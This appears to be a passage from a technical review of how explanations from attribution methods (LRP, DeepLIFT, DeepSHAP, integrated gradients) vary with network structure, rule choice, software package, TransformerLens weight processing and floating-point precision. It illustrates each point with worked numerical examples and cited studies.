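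Merging a normalisation step into the layer before it can still change the explanation. Suppose a layer computes x₁ − 2x₂ and the normalisation step multiplies the result by −1. At (1,1), the layer outputs −1 and the normalisation step turns it into 1. Under the α = 1, β = 0 rule, this relevance of 1 passes back through the normalisation step to the layer. Only x₁ contributes positively there, so it receives all the relevance. The merged layer computes −x₁ + 2x₂, where only x₂ contributes positively, so x₂ receives all the relevance instead.

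Early work handled normalisation layers inconsistently. Bach and colleagues proposed skipping them in the backward pass. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) merged them with adjacent layers instead, but advised against using LRP on networks that combine batch normalisation with fully connected layers. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, extended merging to more complicated networks. They use the term canonisation for the general procedure of rewriting a network, before applying LRP, in a standard form that computes the same function.

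When batch normalisation directly follows a linear layer, canonisation is simple arithmetic. The new weights are the old ones times the normalisation's learned weight, divided by the standard deviation, and the new bias accounts for its shift. DenseNet, an image network with many cross-connections, puts a ReLU between the normalisation and the next linear layer, so Pahde and colleagues swap the two, which requires a ReLU with a different threshold. When normalisation comes before a convolution that pads the edges of the image, the merged bias would have to vary with position, which a standard convolutional layer does not allow.

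*Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) describes Zennit, a PyTorch library that can merge the layers temporarily while it computes the attributions. The user supplies the canoniser, which does the merging, along with the rules. Two analysts could therefore get different maps from the same library, model and rule if one of them left out the canoniser.

With canonisation, layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same result for two networks that differ only in whether someone has already merged the normalisation. It would not remove the difference between the results for networks A and B, which contain no normalisation. The standard form is a convention, since an analyst could turn each normalisation step into a separate small convolution instead of merging it. A shared convention makes results easier to reproduce, but experiments have to show whether it makes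 them more accurate.

### Rules and canonisation on trained networks

In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) tested the informal practice of using different rules in different parts of a network. A typical mixture applies the epsilon or basic rule near the output and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. It may also apply a "flat" rule at the input, which spreads each neuron's relevance evenly over its inputs. They ran CaffeNet on about 10,000 photographs and VGG-16, a deeper network, on 50,000, and measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box around the object.

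| Rule | CaffeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule throughout | 48.0% | 63.2% |
| α = 1, β = 0 throughout | 40.3% | 69.9% |
| Mixture with α = 2, flat rule at the input | 53.2% | 71.4% |
| Relevance spread evenly over the image | 32.2% | 54.7% |

The mixture did best of these on both networks, but the two single rules ranked in opposite orders on the two networks. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute the basic rule's poor result on VGG-16 to depth, because gradients become noisier in deeper networks. This is plausible, but the two tests also used different photographs and different LRP packages. The measure assumes that the networks rely on the object and not the background. To check this, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered each in turn, and covering the object lowered the score for the correct class more than covering the background did.

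Pahde and colleagues compared explanations with and without canonisation for four networks, using up to 640 images from each of 50 classes. One of their measures, faithfulness, is how far the output falls as they blur the regions with the most relevance. For DenseNet-121, canonisation raised faithfulness from 0.15 to 0.31 under LRP-α1β0. For ResNet-18, faithfulness was unchanged to two decimal places under all three settings tested. For EfficientNet-B0, canonisation lowered faithfulness from 0.29 to 0.20 under LRP-α2β1 but raised it from 0.28 to 0.30 under a mixture of rules. Canonisation usually helped in this study, but whether it helped a particular network depended on the rule.

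They also divided a VGG-13 network into four groups of layers and tried six values of γ in each, with and without canonisation, for a total of 2,592 configurations. The best settings differed for faithfulness, localisation and simplicity, and the resulting heatmaps looked different. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* had advised analysts to choose among rules by testing the quality of the heatmaps. Analysts who follow that advice but use different tests can choose different rules, so a second team needs to know which test was used as well as which rule.

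*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) reports the same sensitivity in another test. The researchers arranged four photographs in a square and measured how much of the positive relevance for one class fell on the photograph that showed that class. On VGG19 and ResNet152, the method located the right photograph poorly when γ was 0.01 or less, especially when relevance was traced all the way to the pixels. It did well at every depth when γ was higher. Rao and colleagues suggest that ignoring negative contributions preserves the signs that relevance had near the output, where even simple methods pick out the right photograph. If so, the good score comes partly from leaving out some of what the network computed.

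### Rules for transformers

These experiments used convolutional image classifiers, but transformers contain operations that the original rules do not cover. An attention head multiplies each value vector, which holds information from a position, by an attention weight, which sets how much of that information the head takes. Both depend on the input. Transformers also normalise their activations using a scale computed afresh for each input, so the scale cannot be merged into fixed weights. *AttnLRP* (2024) argues that LRP suits such networks because researchers can write new rules for new operations.

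*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how the available methods differ. Suppose an attention weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5, and the product, 4, has a relevance of 4. Ali and colleagues' 2022 extension of LRP treats the attention weight as a constant, so the value gets all 4. *AttnLRP* assigns 2 to the value and 2 to the weight, then traces the weight's share back to the vectors that determined where the head attended. It can therefore assign relevance to a word that affects the output only by directing attention elsewhere, while Ali's rule assigns that word none.

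The result of the even split also depends on how the network is written. If a program computes a·b·c as (a·b)·c, c gets half the relevance and a and b get a quarter each, but if it computes a·(b·c), a gets half.

*AttnLRP* also passes relevance through the softmax that produces the attention weights. It multiplies each input to the softmax by its gradient, which does not conserve total relevance. Arras and colleagues defend this by arguing that a softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output behaves like a bias.

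The treatment of normalisation can matter even more than that of attention. A simplified layer might divide two numbers by their combined length, √(x₁² + x₂²). At (3,4), its first output is 3/5 = 0.6. Ali's rule treats the divisor as a constant, so x₁ gets 0.6 and x₂ gets 0. Multiplying each input by its true gradient gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero. The total is always zero for this layer because doubling both inputs leaves the output unchanged. Holding the divisor constant keeps the total relevance equal to the output, but ignores that x₂ lowers the first output by making the divisor larger.

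Implementations have also differed in how much of the network they cover. According to Arras and colleagues, early LRP code for transformers did not propagate relevance through the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, and the first complete implementation appeared in 2023. A related method, ALTI-Logit, holds attention and normalisation constant and reports the feed-forward blocks' contributions on their own instead of tracing them to words.

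Published rankings do not show how much these choices matter. ALTI-Logit, Ali's version of LRP and *AttnLRP* had each come first in an earlier evaluation, but none of those evaluations compared ALTI-Logit with either form of LRP. To compare them directly, Arras and colleagues built a test for BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3 from real sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. Each method is used to explain the difference between the logits for the singular and plural verb, and the test measures how much relevance falls on the subject. Grammar determines which word the verb should agree with, but a model could use some other word as its cue, and a rule that correctly identified that word would then score badly.

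Arras and colleagues also replaced the specialised *AttnLRP* code with a simpler calculation based on modified gradients, and proved that it follows the same rules. For ordinary LRP, they suggest testing any implementation by setting all the model's biases to zero and checking whether the relevance of the input words adds up to the logit. This would catch code that loses relevance, but not code that conserves the total and divides it wrongly among the words.

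### Should an explanation depend on structure?

LRP's defenders regard its use of a network's structure as an advantage. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) credits that structure, together with suitable rules, with producing good explanations in one forward and one backward pass. Pahde and colleagues describe rule-based methods as following messages through the network, so that its structure affects them "by design". This view has some merit. Network B adds x₁ twice and then subtracts it once, while A does not, and this difference is relevant to someone who wants to know how each network reached its answer.

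But the α = 1, β = 0 rule does not describe that difference, because its result for B, (4/3, 2/3), leaves out the subtraction, the one step that makes B unusual. The basic rule shows the subtraction in the hidden layer, where h₁ gets 3 and h₂ gets −1, but it gives B the same input attributions as A. A rule's result can therefore depend on a network's structure without representing that structure accurately.

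In an extreme case, Rao and colleagues gave each photograph in the square its own classifier, so that the other three could not affect its score. They then added two neurons that collected activations from the irrelevant photographs and cancelled each other exactly. The output stayed the same, but the α = 1, β = 0 rule now assigned nearly all the relevance to photographs that could not affect it. A smaller example is a network that computes x₁ + 100x₂ − 100x₂, with a separate hidden neuron for each term. At (1,1) the rule gives x₂ about 99% of the relevance, although changing x₂ would do nothing. Training is unlikely to produce such exact cancellation. Even so, a high relevance score under this rule is not enough to show that an input affects the output. An analyst who makes that claim should test it by changing the input and measuring the effect.

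*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) defends LRP without relying on structure. It reports that larger values of γ, especially in lower layers, bring LRP closer to Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order of adding the features. Shapley values depend only on the function and the baseline. If the aim is to estimate them, LRP is an approximation that takes little compute, and any difference between its results for A and B is an error. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values for both networks are (1,1), so increasing γ makes the approximation worse on network B. The reported trend may well hold for many trained networks, but it is not guaranteed for any particular one.

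Experiments on trained networks also test whether the rules capture what a model has learned. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) applied a test that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, which ought to change the explanation. LRP and most of the other methods with modified backward rules failed. Pahde and colleagues measured how similar the map for one class was to the map for another class chosen at random. On VGG-16, a mixture of rules scored 0.57, while the α = 1, β = 0 rule without canonisation scored 1.00. The maps from the α = 1, β = 0 rule were practically the same for both classes, so they could not explain why the network preferred one class to another.

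In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions reveal a shortcut that a network has learned. They trained classifiers on photographs of cats and dogs with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The first group learned to use the watermark: their area under the ROC curve fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. Yet both versions of LRP tested, epsilon and alpha-beta, highlighted the watermark in all three groups. Across all the attribution methods, the training condition explained at most 3% of the variation in how strongly they highlighted it. Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, so the maps may have held information that this measure missed. Integrated gradients, which does not depend on how a network is written, also highlighted the watermark,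 so LRP's use of structure cannot explain this failure.

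## Tests of one software library against another

In their watermark experiment, Clark and colleagues ran integrated gradients and the epsilon version of LRP in Captum 0.7.0, and the alpha-beta version of LRP in Zennit, all with default settings. If the two versions of LRP had disagreed, the cause could have been the rule or the package. Distinguishing between these causes requires running the same method on the same model and input in both packages.

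Koenen and Wright wrote innsight, an attribution package for the R programming language. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), they tested several attribution methods to see whether innsight gave the same results as five Python packages: Captum, Zennit, iNNvestigate, SHAP and deeplift.

### The innsight validation

Koenen and Wright designed 32 small network architectures. Some were dense networks with 10 inputs and 64 hidden units, and the rest were convolutional networks for 32×32-pixel colour images. The architectures varied in activation function (ReLU or tanh), number of outputs (one or five), type of pooling, and whether the neurons had biases. Koenen and Wright gave each architecture 50 sets of random weights, which made 1,600 untrained models, and ran 16 random inputs through each model.

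For every method, they calculated the average absolute difference between innsight's attributions and the other package's. They tolerated differences of up to 10⁻⁶ because the packages use single-precision numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. They left out methods that depend on random sampling, such as expected gradients, because two packages would draw different samples.

The test also covered DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, which are related to the methods in the previous sections. DeepLIFT compares an input with a baseline, as integrated gradients does, but works backwards through the layers, as LRP does. It replaces the gradient at each non-linear operation with a multiplier, which is the change in the operation's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in the operation's own input. DeepSHAP repeats DeepLIFT with many baselines, 32 in this test, and averages the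 results.

| Method | Packages that largely matched innsight | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient times input | All that offer them | None |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | Captum, Zennit, iNNvestigate | deeplift uses another integration rule |
| DeepLIFT | Captum, deeplift | Some networks with tanh |
| DeepSHAP | Captum | SHAP treats max pooling differently |
| LRP, basic and epsilon rules | Captum, Zennit, iNNvestigate | A few iNNvestigate results, mostly with tanh |
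| LRP, alpha-beta rule | Zennit | iNNvestigate treats biases differently |

The packages give different integrated gradients because they approximate the integral differently. The deeplift package uses a midpoint sum, while innsight and Zennit use a right-hand sum. In the earlier 20-step example of x₁·x₂, the midpoint sum gave 0.5 and the right-hand sum gave 0.525, a gap 25,000 times the tolerance. Captum lets the user choose the method, and its results matched innsight's when it used a right-hand sum. They would not have matched as closely with Captum's default, Gauss-Legendre.

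In DeepLIFT's standard version, every difference above the tolerance came from networks with tanh, a function that flattens out near 1 and −1. The largest were about 10⁻³. On the flat stretches, DeepLIFT calculates its multiplier by dividing one tiny change by another, which magnifies rounding error. Just below 1, single-precision numbers come in steps of about 0.00000006. If a tanh unit's input rises from 5 to 5.001, its output rises by about 0.00000018, or three steps. A rounding difference of one step between PyTorch and TensorFlow would change the multiplier by a third.

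The disagreement over max pooling is about the rule for assigning credit itself. A max-pooling layer outputs the largest number in a group. Suppose the group is (5,1) for the input and (0,2) for the baseline, so the output rises from 2 for the baseline to 5 for the input. According to Koenen and Wright, SHAP uses a "cross maximum", the larger of the two outputs, as a common reference point. That rule gives the whole change of 3 to the first position and nothing to the second. A rule that credited each maximum separately would give 5 to the first position and −2 to the second. Both pairs add up to 3, so both satisfy completeness.

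Koenen and Wright illustrate the disagreement over biases with a single neuron that has a weight of 1, a bias of −0.25 and an input of 1, so its output is 0.75. With α = 1 and β = 0, the alpha-beta rule shares the output among the positive contributions only. The input's contribution of 1 is the only positive one, so the input should get 1/1 × 0.75 = 0.75. The innsight library returns this value, but iNNvestigate returns 1. Koenen and Wright think iNNvestigate probably counts the negative bias among the positive contributions, which would give 1/(1 − 0.25) × 0.75 = 1. With α = 2, innsight returns 1.5 and iNNvestigate returns 2.

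The value of 1 is hard to defend as an analytic choice, because with α = 1 the rule should not pass on more relevance than the neuron received. The size of the error depends on the bias, so in a larger network the error would inflate some neurons' relevance more than others' and could change which inputs rank highest.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a protocol for comparing methods that also works for comparing packages. The analyst first confirms that both calculations explain the same output and the same features, then compares their baselines and their ways of removing a feature, and then measures each one's approximation error against a run that uses more computation. A disagreement counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks. The gap over integrated gradients would disappear, since both sums approach the same integral as the number of steps grows. The differences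 over max pooling and biases would count as substantive, because extra computation does not remove them.

Some of the agreement in the table also depended on matching the packages' settings. Captum and iNNvestigate always apply LRP's basic rule to average-pooling layers, so Koenen and Wright had to set innsight to do the same before comparing. Two analysts who ran LRP in different packages with default settings might find larger differences than this test did.

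### Two rules called DeepLIFT

The name DeepLIFT covers two rules, Rescale and RevealCancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2 to a ReLU, and both contribute 0 at the baseline. Their sum and the ReLU's output both rise from 0 to 1, so Rescale uses a multiplier of 1 for both inputs, and the attributions are 3 and −2.

RevealCancel treats the positive and negative parts separately and averages the effect of adding each one before and after the other. Adding 3 first raises the output by 3, and adding it after −2 raises the output by 1, so the positive input gets 2. The same calculation gives the negative input −1. Both rules satisfy completeness.

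The deeplift and innsight packages offer both of DeepLIFT's rules, Rescale and RevealCancel. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists only Rescale as supported. If a paper reports "DeepLIFT" without naming the rule or the package, a second team has to guess which rule it used. Naming the rule may not be enough either, because when batch normalisation sits between a convolution and its activation function, innsight applies Rescale to that activation even if the user asked for RevealCancel.

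### A genomics model in tangermeme and Captum

tangermeme is a Python library for analysing models that take DNA sequences as input. Its tutorial *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* compares its DeepSHAP code with Captum's on a trained BPNet. This convolutional network takes 2,114 bases of DNA and predicts the results of an experiment that measures where the protein GATA2 binds. One output predicts the total number of sequencing reads, and another predicts how the reads are spread over 1,000 positions. The tutorial inserts AGATAAG, a pattern that GATA2 binds strongly, into a random sequence and uses 20 shuffled copies of the sequence as baselines.

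The two libraries gave identical attributions for the total count. But tangermeme reported convergence deltas below 2 × 10⁻⁷, while Captum reported deltas between about −2.3 and −3.8. A user who looked only at Captum's deltas would have thought the correct attributions were badly wrong.

The cause is a correction that DNA models need. These models represent each position by four numbers, one for each base, with a 1 for the base present and 0 for the rest. Replacing G with A therefore changes two numbers. The correction combines these changes into one score for each base, which measures the effect of having that base instead of the one in the baseline.

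For example, suppose the baseline has G, the input has A, and the multipliers are 2 for A, 0.5 for G, and 1 for both C and T. Before the correction, A gets 2 and G gets −0.5, which add up to the true change in output of 1.5. After the correction, A gets 1.5, G gets 0, and C and T get 0.5 each, for a total of 2.5. This total need not match the change in output, because it includes scores for C and T, which are not in the sequence.

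Captum calculates the delta after any such custom correction, and tangermeme calculates it before. Without the correction, Captum's deltas in the tutorial shrank to about 2 × 10⁻⁷ or less. Captum's documentation warns that the delta is not guaranteed when the user supplies a custom function.

### When a layer is missing from the list

More seriously, the attributions for the other BPNet output were wrong, and no warning appeared. DeepLIFT explains a single number, so the tutorial combined the 1,000 predictions by multiplying each logit by its probability and summing the products. This step is non-linear and needs its own DeepLIFT multiplier.

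Captum and tangermeme use PyTorch's ordinary gradients except at layer types on an internal list, where they substitute a multiplier. The tutorial's custom layer was not on the list, so they used its ordinary gradient. If a layer squares its input and the input rises from 1 to 3, the output rises from 1 to 9. The multiplier should be 8/2 = 4, which gives an attribution of 8, but the ordinary gradient at 3 is 6, which gives an attribution of 12.

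On BPNet, the missing layer produced convergence deltas between 0.66 and 1.40. tangermeme printed a warning, while Captum returned the same wrong attributions without reporting the error. After the tutorial added the layer to tangermeme's list, the deltas fell below 10⁻⁶. Adding it to Captum required editing a dictionary deep inside the library, and Captum's deltas then also fell to nearly zero.

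The wrong attributions looked plausible. For the AGATAAG sequence, they highlighted the right pattern but showed it too strongly. The tutorial then repeated the test with GATAA, a weaker version of the pattern. The wrong attributions still highlighted it, but the corrected ones did not, and the model's predicted profile had little visible structure. A biologist using the wrong attributions could have reported that the model recognised a binding site that it barely responded to.

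The design of innsight makes this error less likely. It builds a copy of the model with the attribution method already inside each layer, so it needs an equivalent for every layer and cannot fall back on the ordinary gradient. As a result, it accepts far fewer models.

### What the convergence check catches and misses

A convergence check is good at detecting a missing layer because the resulting error is usually large. The tutorial suggests that such errors routinely produce deltas above 0.01, while rounding error usually stays at 0.001 or less. Rounding error also depends on the hardware. For the same attributions, a graphics processor gave deltas of up to about 10⁻⁴, several hundred times the largest delta on an ordinary processor, though the attributions did not differ systematically. In double precision, which stores about 16 digits, the deltas on both processors fell below 10⁻¹⁵. Rerunning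 a suspicious result in double precision is therefore an easy way to distinguish rounding error from a missing layer. The threshold of 0.01 also has to suit the model's output, and would be far too loose if the model's probability changed by only 0.02 between baseline and input.

As with baselines and LRP rules, a correct total does not show that the individual shares are right. Both treatments of max pooling and both DeepLIFT rules would pass the check.

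A similar problem could go undetected in LRP. A GitHub user reported that Captum's α = 1, β = 0 rule removes negative weights, whereas the published rule removes negative contributions. The two rules differ when an activation is negative. Suppose activations of 2 and −1 have weights of 1 and −1. They contribute 2 and 1 to an output of 3, and the published rule gives them relevances of 2 and 1. If Captum works as the user describes, it discards the second weight and gives them relevances of 3 and 0, which also add up to 3. ReLU outputs are never negative, so in many networks the problem would mainly affect the input layer. Koenen and Wright do not list the alpha-beta rule among the methods that Captum supports, so their test did not cover it.

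Biases make the LRP check harder to interpret. If the neuron in Koenen and Wright's example had a bias of +0.25 instead of −0.25, its output would be 1.25 and the correct relevance for the input would be 1, because the remaining 0.25 is assigned to the bias. A total below the output is therefore normal. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero, which removes this ambiguity but would also have hidden the iNNvestigate discrepancy, because it appears only in networks with biases.

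Comparing packages catches some errors that a convergence check misses, but two packages can share a fault. In a GitHub thread about Zennit, *Numerical instability in ResNet50 heatmaps*, a commenter reports the same instability in implementations unrelated to Zennit when they combined the gamma rule with a particular canonisation. Captum and tangermeme also produced the same wrong BPNet attributions until someone registered the missing layer.

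### What has changed in newer versions

Koenen and Wright tested Captum 0.6.0, Zennit 0.5.0, SHAP 0.44.0, iNNvestigate 2.0.2 and deeplift 0.6.13. They had to run the packages in separate environments because the required versions of Python and TensorFlow differed so much, which makes the test awkward to repeat. Release notes, source code and bug reports give some idea of which disagreements remain, but they are weaker evidence than a rerun.

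SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), which run to version 0.52.0 (May 2026), list no change to max pooling since the tested version, so the disagreement between SHAP and Captum has probably persisted. Its cause is less certain. Koenen and Wright attributed it to SHAP's use of a cross maximum, but Captum's current source code also uses one. Either Captum has changed since version 0.6.0, or the cross maximum is not the whole explanation.

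SHAP became better at detecting its own errors in October 2023, when its developers added a check to the PyTorch version of DeepExplainer, its DeepSHAP tool. The check tests whether attributions sum correctly. PyTorch users previously had to run it themselves, but now it runs by default. Users can still switch it off. Developers of another project did this in their tests after the check caused failures, and noted on GitHub that the values might then be inaccurate.

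DeepExplainer also handles a growing number of layers. In April 2024, SHAP's GitHub issues included a warning about an unrecognised PyTorch layer and a report that DeepExplainer's attributions for a TensorFlow model did not add up to the model's output. Later releases added PyTorch support for the SELU activation function and for two simple layers that leave values unchanged or only rearrange them. SHAP still describes its PyTorch support as preliminary.

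Captum has changed more. Its DeepLIFT code now recognises many operations that a programmer writes directly instead of as a named layer, including multiplication, division, softmax and matrix multiplication. The BPNet calculation multiplied logits by probabilities, so current Captum may handle it without manual registration, but only a rerun would confirm that. Other operations still receive an ordinary gradient without a warning. The code has a rule for squares but none for cubes, so if a model cubes its input, moving from 1 to 2 changes the output by 7, but the ordinary gradient at 2 would give an attribution of 12. A user would have to request the convergence delta to notice the error.

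Two accounts of how iNNvestigate handles the bias are inconsistent. Shreyas911, in *Relevances not conserved in A1B0, W2, Bounded*, reported that the package did not conserve relevance under three LRP rules, including α = 1, β = 0. The report reproduces the package's output with a formula that adds the bias to the denominator only if it is positive. With a positive bias, the published rule also implies some loss of relevance. With a negative bias, the report's formula would give 0.75 in Koenen and Wright's example, but they observed 1. Shreyas911's issue was still awaiting assessment, and nobody was assigned to it.

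### Small networks and language models

Each test comes from developers of one of the packages it compared. Koenen and Wright had an interest in finding agreement, and tangermeme's developer had an interest in finding faults in Captum. They all published their code, so others can check the results.

A more important limitation is the choice of models. The innsight test is broad but uses shallow networks with random weights. A formula error, such as the one involving biases, shows up clearly in these networks, but the test gives little indication of how large the same error would be in a trained network, where weights and biases follow patterns and relevance passes through many more layers. Koenen and Wright found that small DeepLIFT errors accumulated even when DeepSHAP averaged over 32 baselines. The tangermeme test uses a trained network, but only one, with two inserted patterns.

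Neither test includes a transformer. The innsight package doesn't support attention layers, so extending its validation to a transformer would require new code. Captum 0.8.0 added more gradient-based attribution methods for language models, as well as DeepLIFT rules for softmax and matrix multiplication, which attention uses. LRP variants for transformers disagree about how to split credit between two quantities that both vary. Agreement between packages on a network with 64 hidden units gives little assurance that they would agree on a transformer.

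## Model loading, weight processing and numerical precision

Two analysts who load the same model with the same library can start from different weights. Many studies of circuits use TransformerLens, a Python library for reading and replacing a language model's activations. Until April 2026, its standard loader modified a model's weights by default, but the new loader leaves them unchanged.

On 17 April, Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, announced a new loader, TransformerBridge, which wraps the original model code from Hugging Face, the main distributor of open models, and keeps the raw weights. Earlier versions of TransformerLens ran every model through the library's own transformer code. Someone had to adapt that code for each new architecture, and any departure from the original could introduce an error. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, had criticised this approach for causing numerical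 mismatches with the original models. Users who want the old processing must now call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. Version 4.0.0 removed the old loader in September 2026, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), which used an older version for its experiments.

An analyst who updates the loading line of an old script but forgets the extra call may get different numbers without an error message. The call also changes the loaded model permanently, so in a notebook the result can depend on which cells the analyst has already run.

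TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that raw weights give "different (wrong) attributions" in two analyses. Direct logit attribution estimates how much each component adds to each token's logit. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Whether the results from raw weights are wrong or only different depends on the weight-processing step.

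### What the processing does

Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream. Before the next component reads this total, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. At the end, a matrix called the unembedding turns the normalised stream into one logit per token. The old loader made four changes by default:

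| Step | What it does | What it preserves | What it alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold LayerNorm | Moves the learned scale and bias into the next layer's weights | All outputs | Weights and normalised activations |
| Centre the writing weights | Removes the mean from what each component adds to the stream | All outputs, if LayerNorm comes before every read | Residual stream activations |
| Centre the unembedding | Subtracts the average logit from every token's logit | Probabilities and logit differences | Individual logits |
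| Fold value biases | Moves a constant from each attention head into the layer's output bias | All outputs | The head's own activations |

Folding works like the merging of batch normalisation described earlier. Direct logit attribution needs the learned scales. Suppose a component writes 1 and −1 to a residual stream of two numbers, the standard deviation is 1, and the scales are 2 and 0.5. If the logit difference between tokens A and B is the sum of the two scaled numbers, the component contributes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. An analyst who multiplies the component's output by the raw unembedding leaves out the scales and wrongly gets 1 − 1 = 0, but could correct this by applying the scales by hand.

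Folding cannot remove the division by the input-dependent standard deviation, as *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) points out. Analysts usually treat the standard deviation as constant, as Ali's version of LRP does, which is another approximation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models by fine-tuning, which raised the largest model's loss by only 0.03. Direct logit attribution then gave exact direct effects. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate activation patching, did not become significantly more accurate, so LayerNorm was probably not its main source of error.

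Centring the writing weights is safe in GPT-2 because LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) gives this reason for centring. But centring can change measurements of the residual stream. For example, the activations (5, 7) and (7, 5) point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95. After centring, they become (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which point in opposite directions. The effect would usually be less extreme in real residual streams, which have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Still, a study that compares activations by length or similarity should state whether it centred them. Centring is not valid for models with RMSNorm, a common alternative to LayerNorm, because RMSNorm does not subtract the mean.

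Folding value biases into a layer's output bias can change the result of an ablation. Suppose a head's activation is 3, of which 1 is a constant bias. After folding, the activation is 2 and the constant has moved to the output bias. Setting the activation to zero therefore removes 3 from the raw model but only 2 from the processed one. Replacing the activation with its value from another prompt has the same effect in both models, because the constant cancels.

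### Does the component promote token B?

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and a component adds 3 to A's logit and 1 to B's. Centring the unembedding subtracts the mean, 2, so the component now adds 1 to A's logit and −1 to B's. The difference is still 2, so if the tokens started with equal probability, the component lowers B's probability from 50% to 12% with either set of weights. But an analyst who looks at the sign of each contribution would report that the component promotes B in the raw model and suppresses it in the centred one.

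The sign of the centred contribution matches the direction of the change in probability here, but it doesn't always. Suppose there is also a token C, which starts with almost no probability, and the component lowers its logit by 7. The mean is now −1, so the centred contributions are 4 for A, 2 for B and −6 for C. B's contribution is positive, yet its probability falls to about 12%, because the logit of A, the only other token with much probability, rises more.

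An uncentred contribution measures how far B's logit moved, and a centred one measures how far it moved relative to the average token. These are different quantities, so calling the uncentred one "wrong" is too strong. Neither measures the change in B's probability. Analysts can avoid the discrepancy by reporting a logit difference, which centring does not affect.

### Rounding, batches and graphics processors

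Processing that changes nothing in exact arithmetic can still change the last digits of a result through floating-point error. The size of that error depends on the number format.

| Format | Gap between numbers just above 1 | Largest number |
|---|---|---|
| fp64 (float64, double precision) | 0.0000000000000002 | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| fp32 (single precision) | 0.0000001 | about 10³⁸ |
| fp16 | 0.001 | 65,504 |
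| bf16 | 0.008 | about 10³⁸ |

The order of addition affects the result less in more precise number formats. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In bf16, adding the two small numbers first gives about 1.008, but starting from 1 and adding them one at a time gives exactly 1. In fp32, both orders give the same answer.

To run a large matrix multiplication quickly on a graphics processor (GPU), software splits it into pieces according to the chip and the size of the matrices. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains how this split also fixes the order of addition, and cites a slowdown of up to 20% from keeping that order constant. Running more prompts in a batch makes the matrices larger, so a prompt's activations can depend on how many other prompts run alongside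 it.

Rerunning the same batch on the same GPU usually gives identical results, so it will not reveal this variation. Exceptions include operations that add numbers in whatever order parallel threads finish, which can vary from run to run. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) studied these operations in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*.

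In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how batch size affects the activations of three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In bf16, changing the batch size shifted activations at the end of the prompt by a median of 0.5% to 1.3%. The shift was about eight times smaller in fp16, which matches the difference in spacing between the numbers each format can represent. In fp32, the activations of two models were almost always identical across batch sizes, and those of the third, Gemma-3-4B, moved by about 0.00005%. For Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 moved activations slightly more than switching from fp32 to bf16 did. Gemma did not work in fp16 because its activations exceeded the format's maximum of 65,504 and became "not a number".

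*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found the same ratio between bf16 and fp16 errors, and found that errors were 8,192 times larger in fp16 than in fp32. In fp32, changing the batch never changed the model's choice of token in 32,640 steps, but fp32 needs roughly twice the memory and computation.

A model's activations can also depend on whether it processes a text token by token or in a single pass. While generating, a model stores activations for earlier tokens in a cache. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) compared caches built in these two ways from the same text, for 200 exam questions. In bf16, the cached activations differed by a median of 1.2%, and the rest of the response changed for 166 questions. In fp32, they differed by 0.0004% and no response changed. Interpretability researchers often record activations by feeding a finished text back to the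 model in one pass, so in bf16 the recorded activations may differ by about 1% from the ones that produced the text.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran fp32 matrix multiplications on three types of NVIDIA GPU and found differences of at most about 0.0005% of the output's scale. They also warn that software may silently round fp32 inputs to about the precision of fp16 to use faster circuits. Experiments reported as fp32 may therefore have run at lower precision than the researchers thought.

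Cooper and colleagues also traced some apparent hardware noise to a difference in prompts. The chat template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt, so runs on different days used different prompts. This made responses diverge between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts.

Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, found correlated rounding errors when multiplying random matrices singly and in batches. If the errors had been independent, the largest output should have changed in 1.36% of bf16 trials, but it never changed in 10,000. An error bar that assumes independent rounding noise could therefore be very inaccurate.

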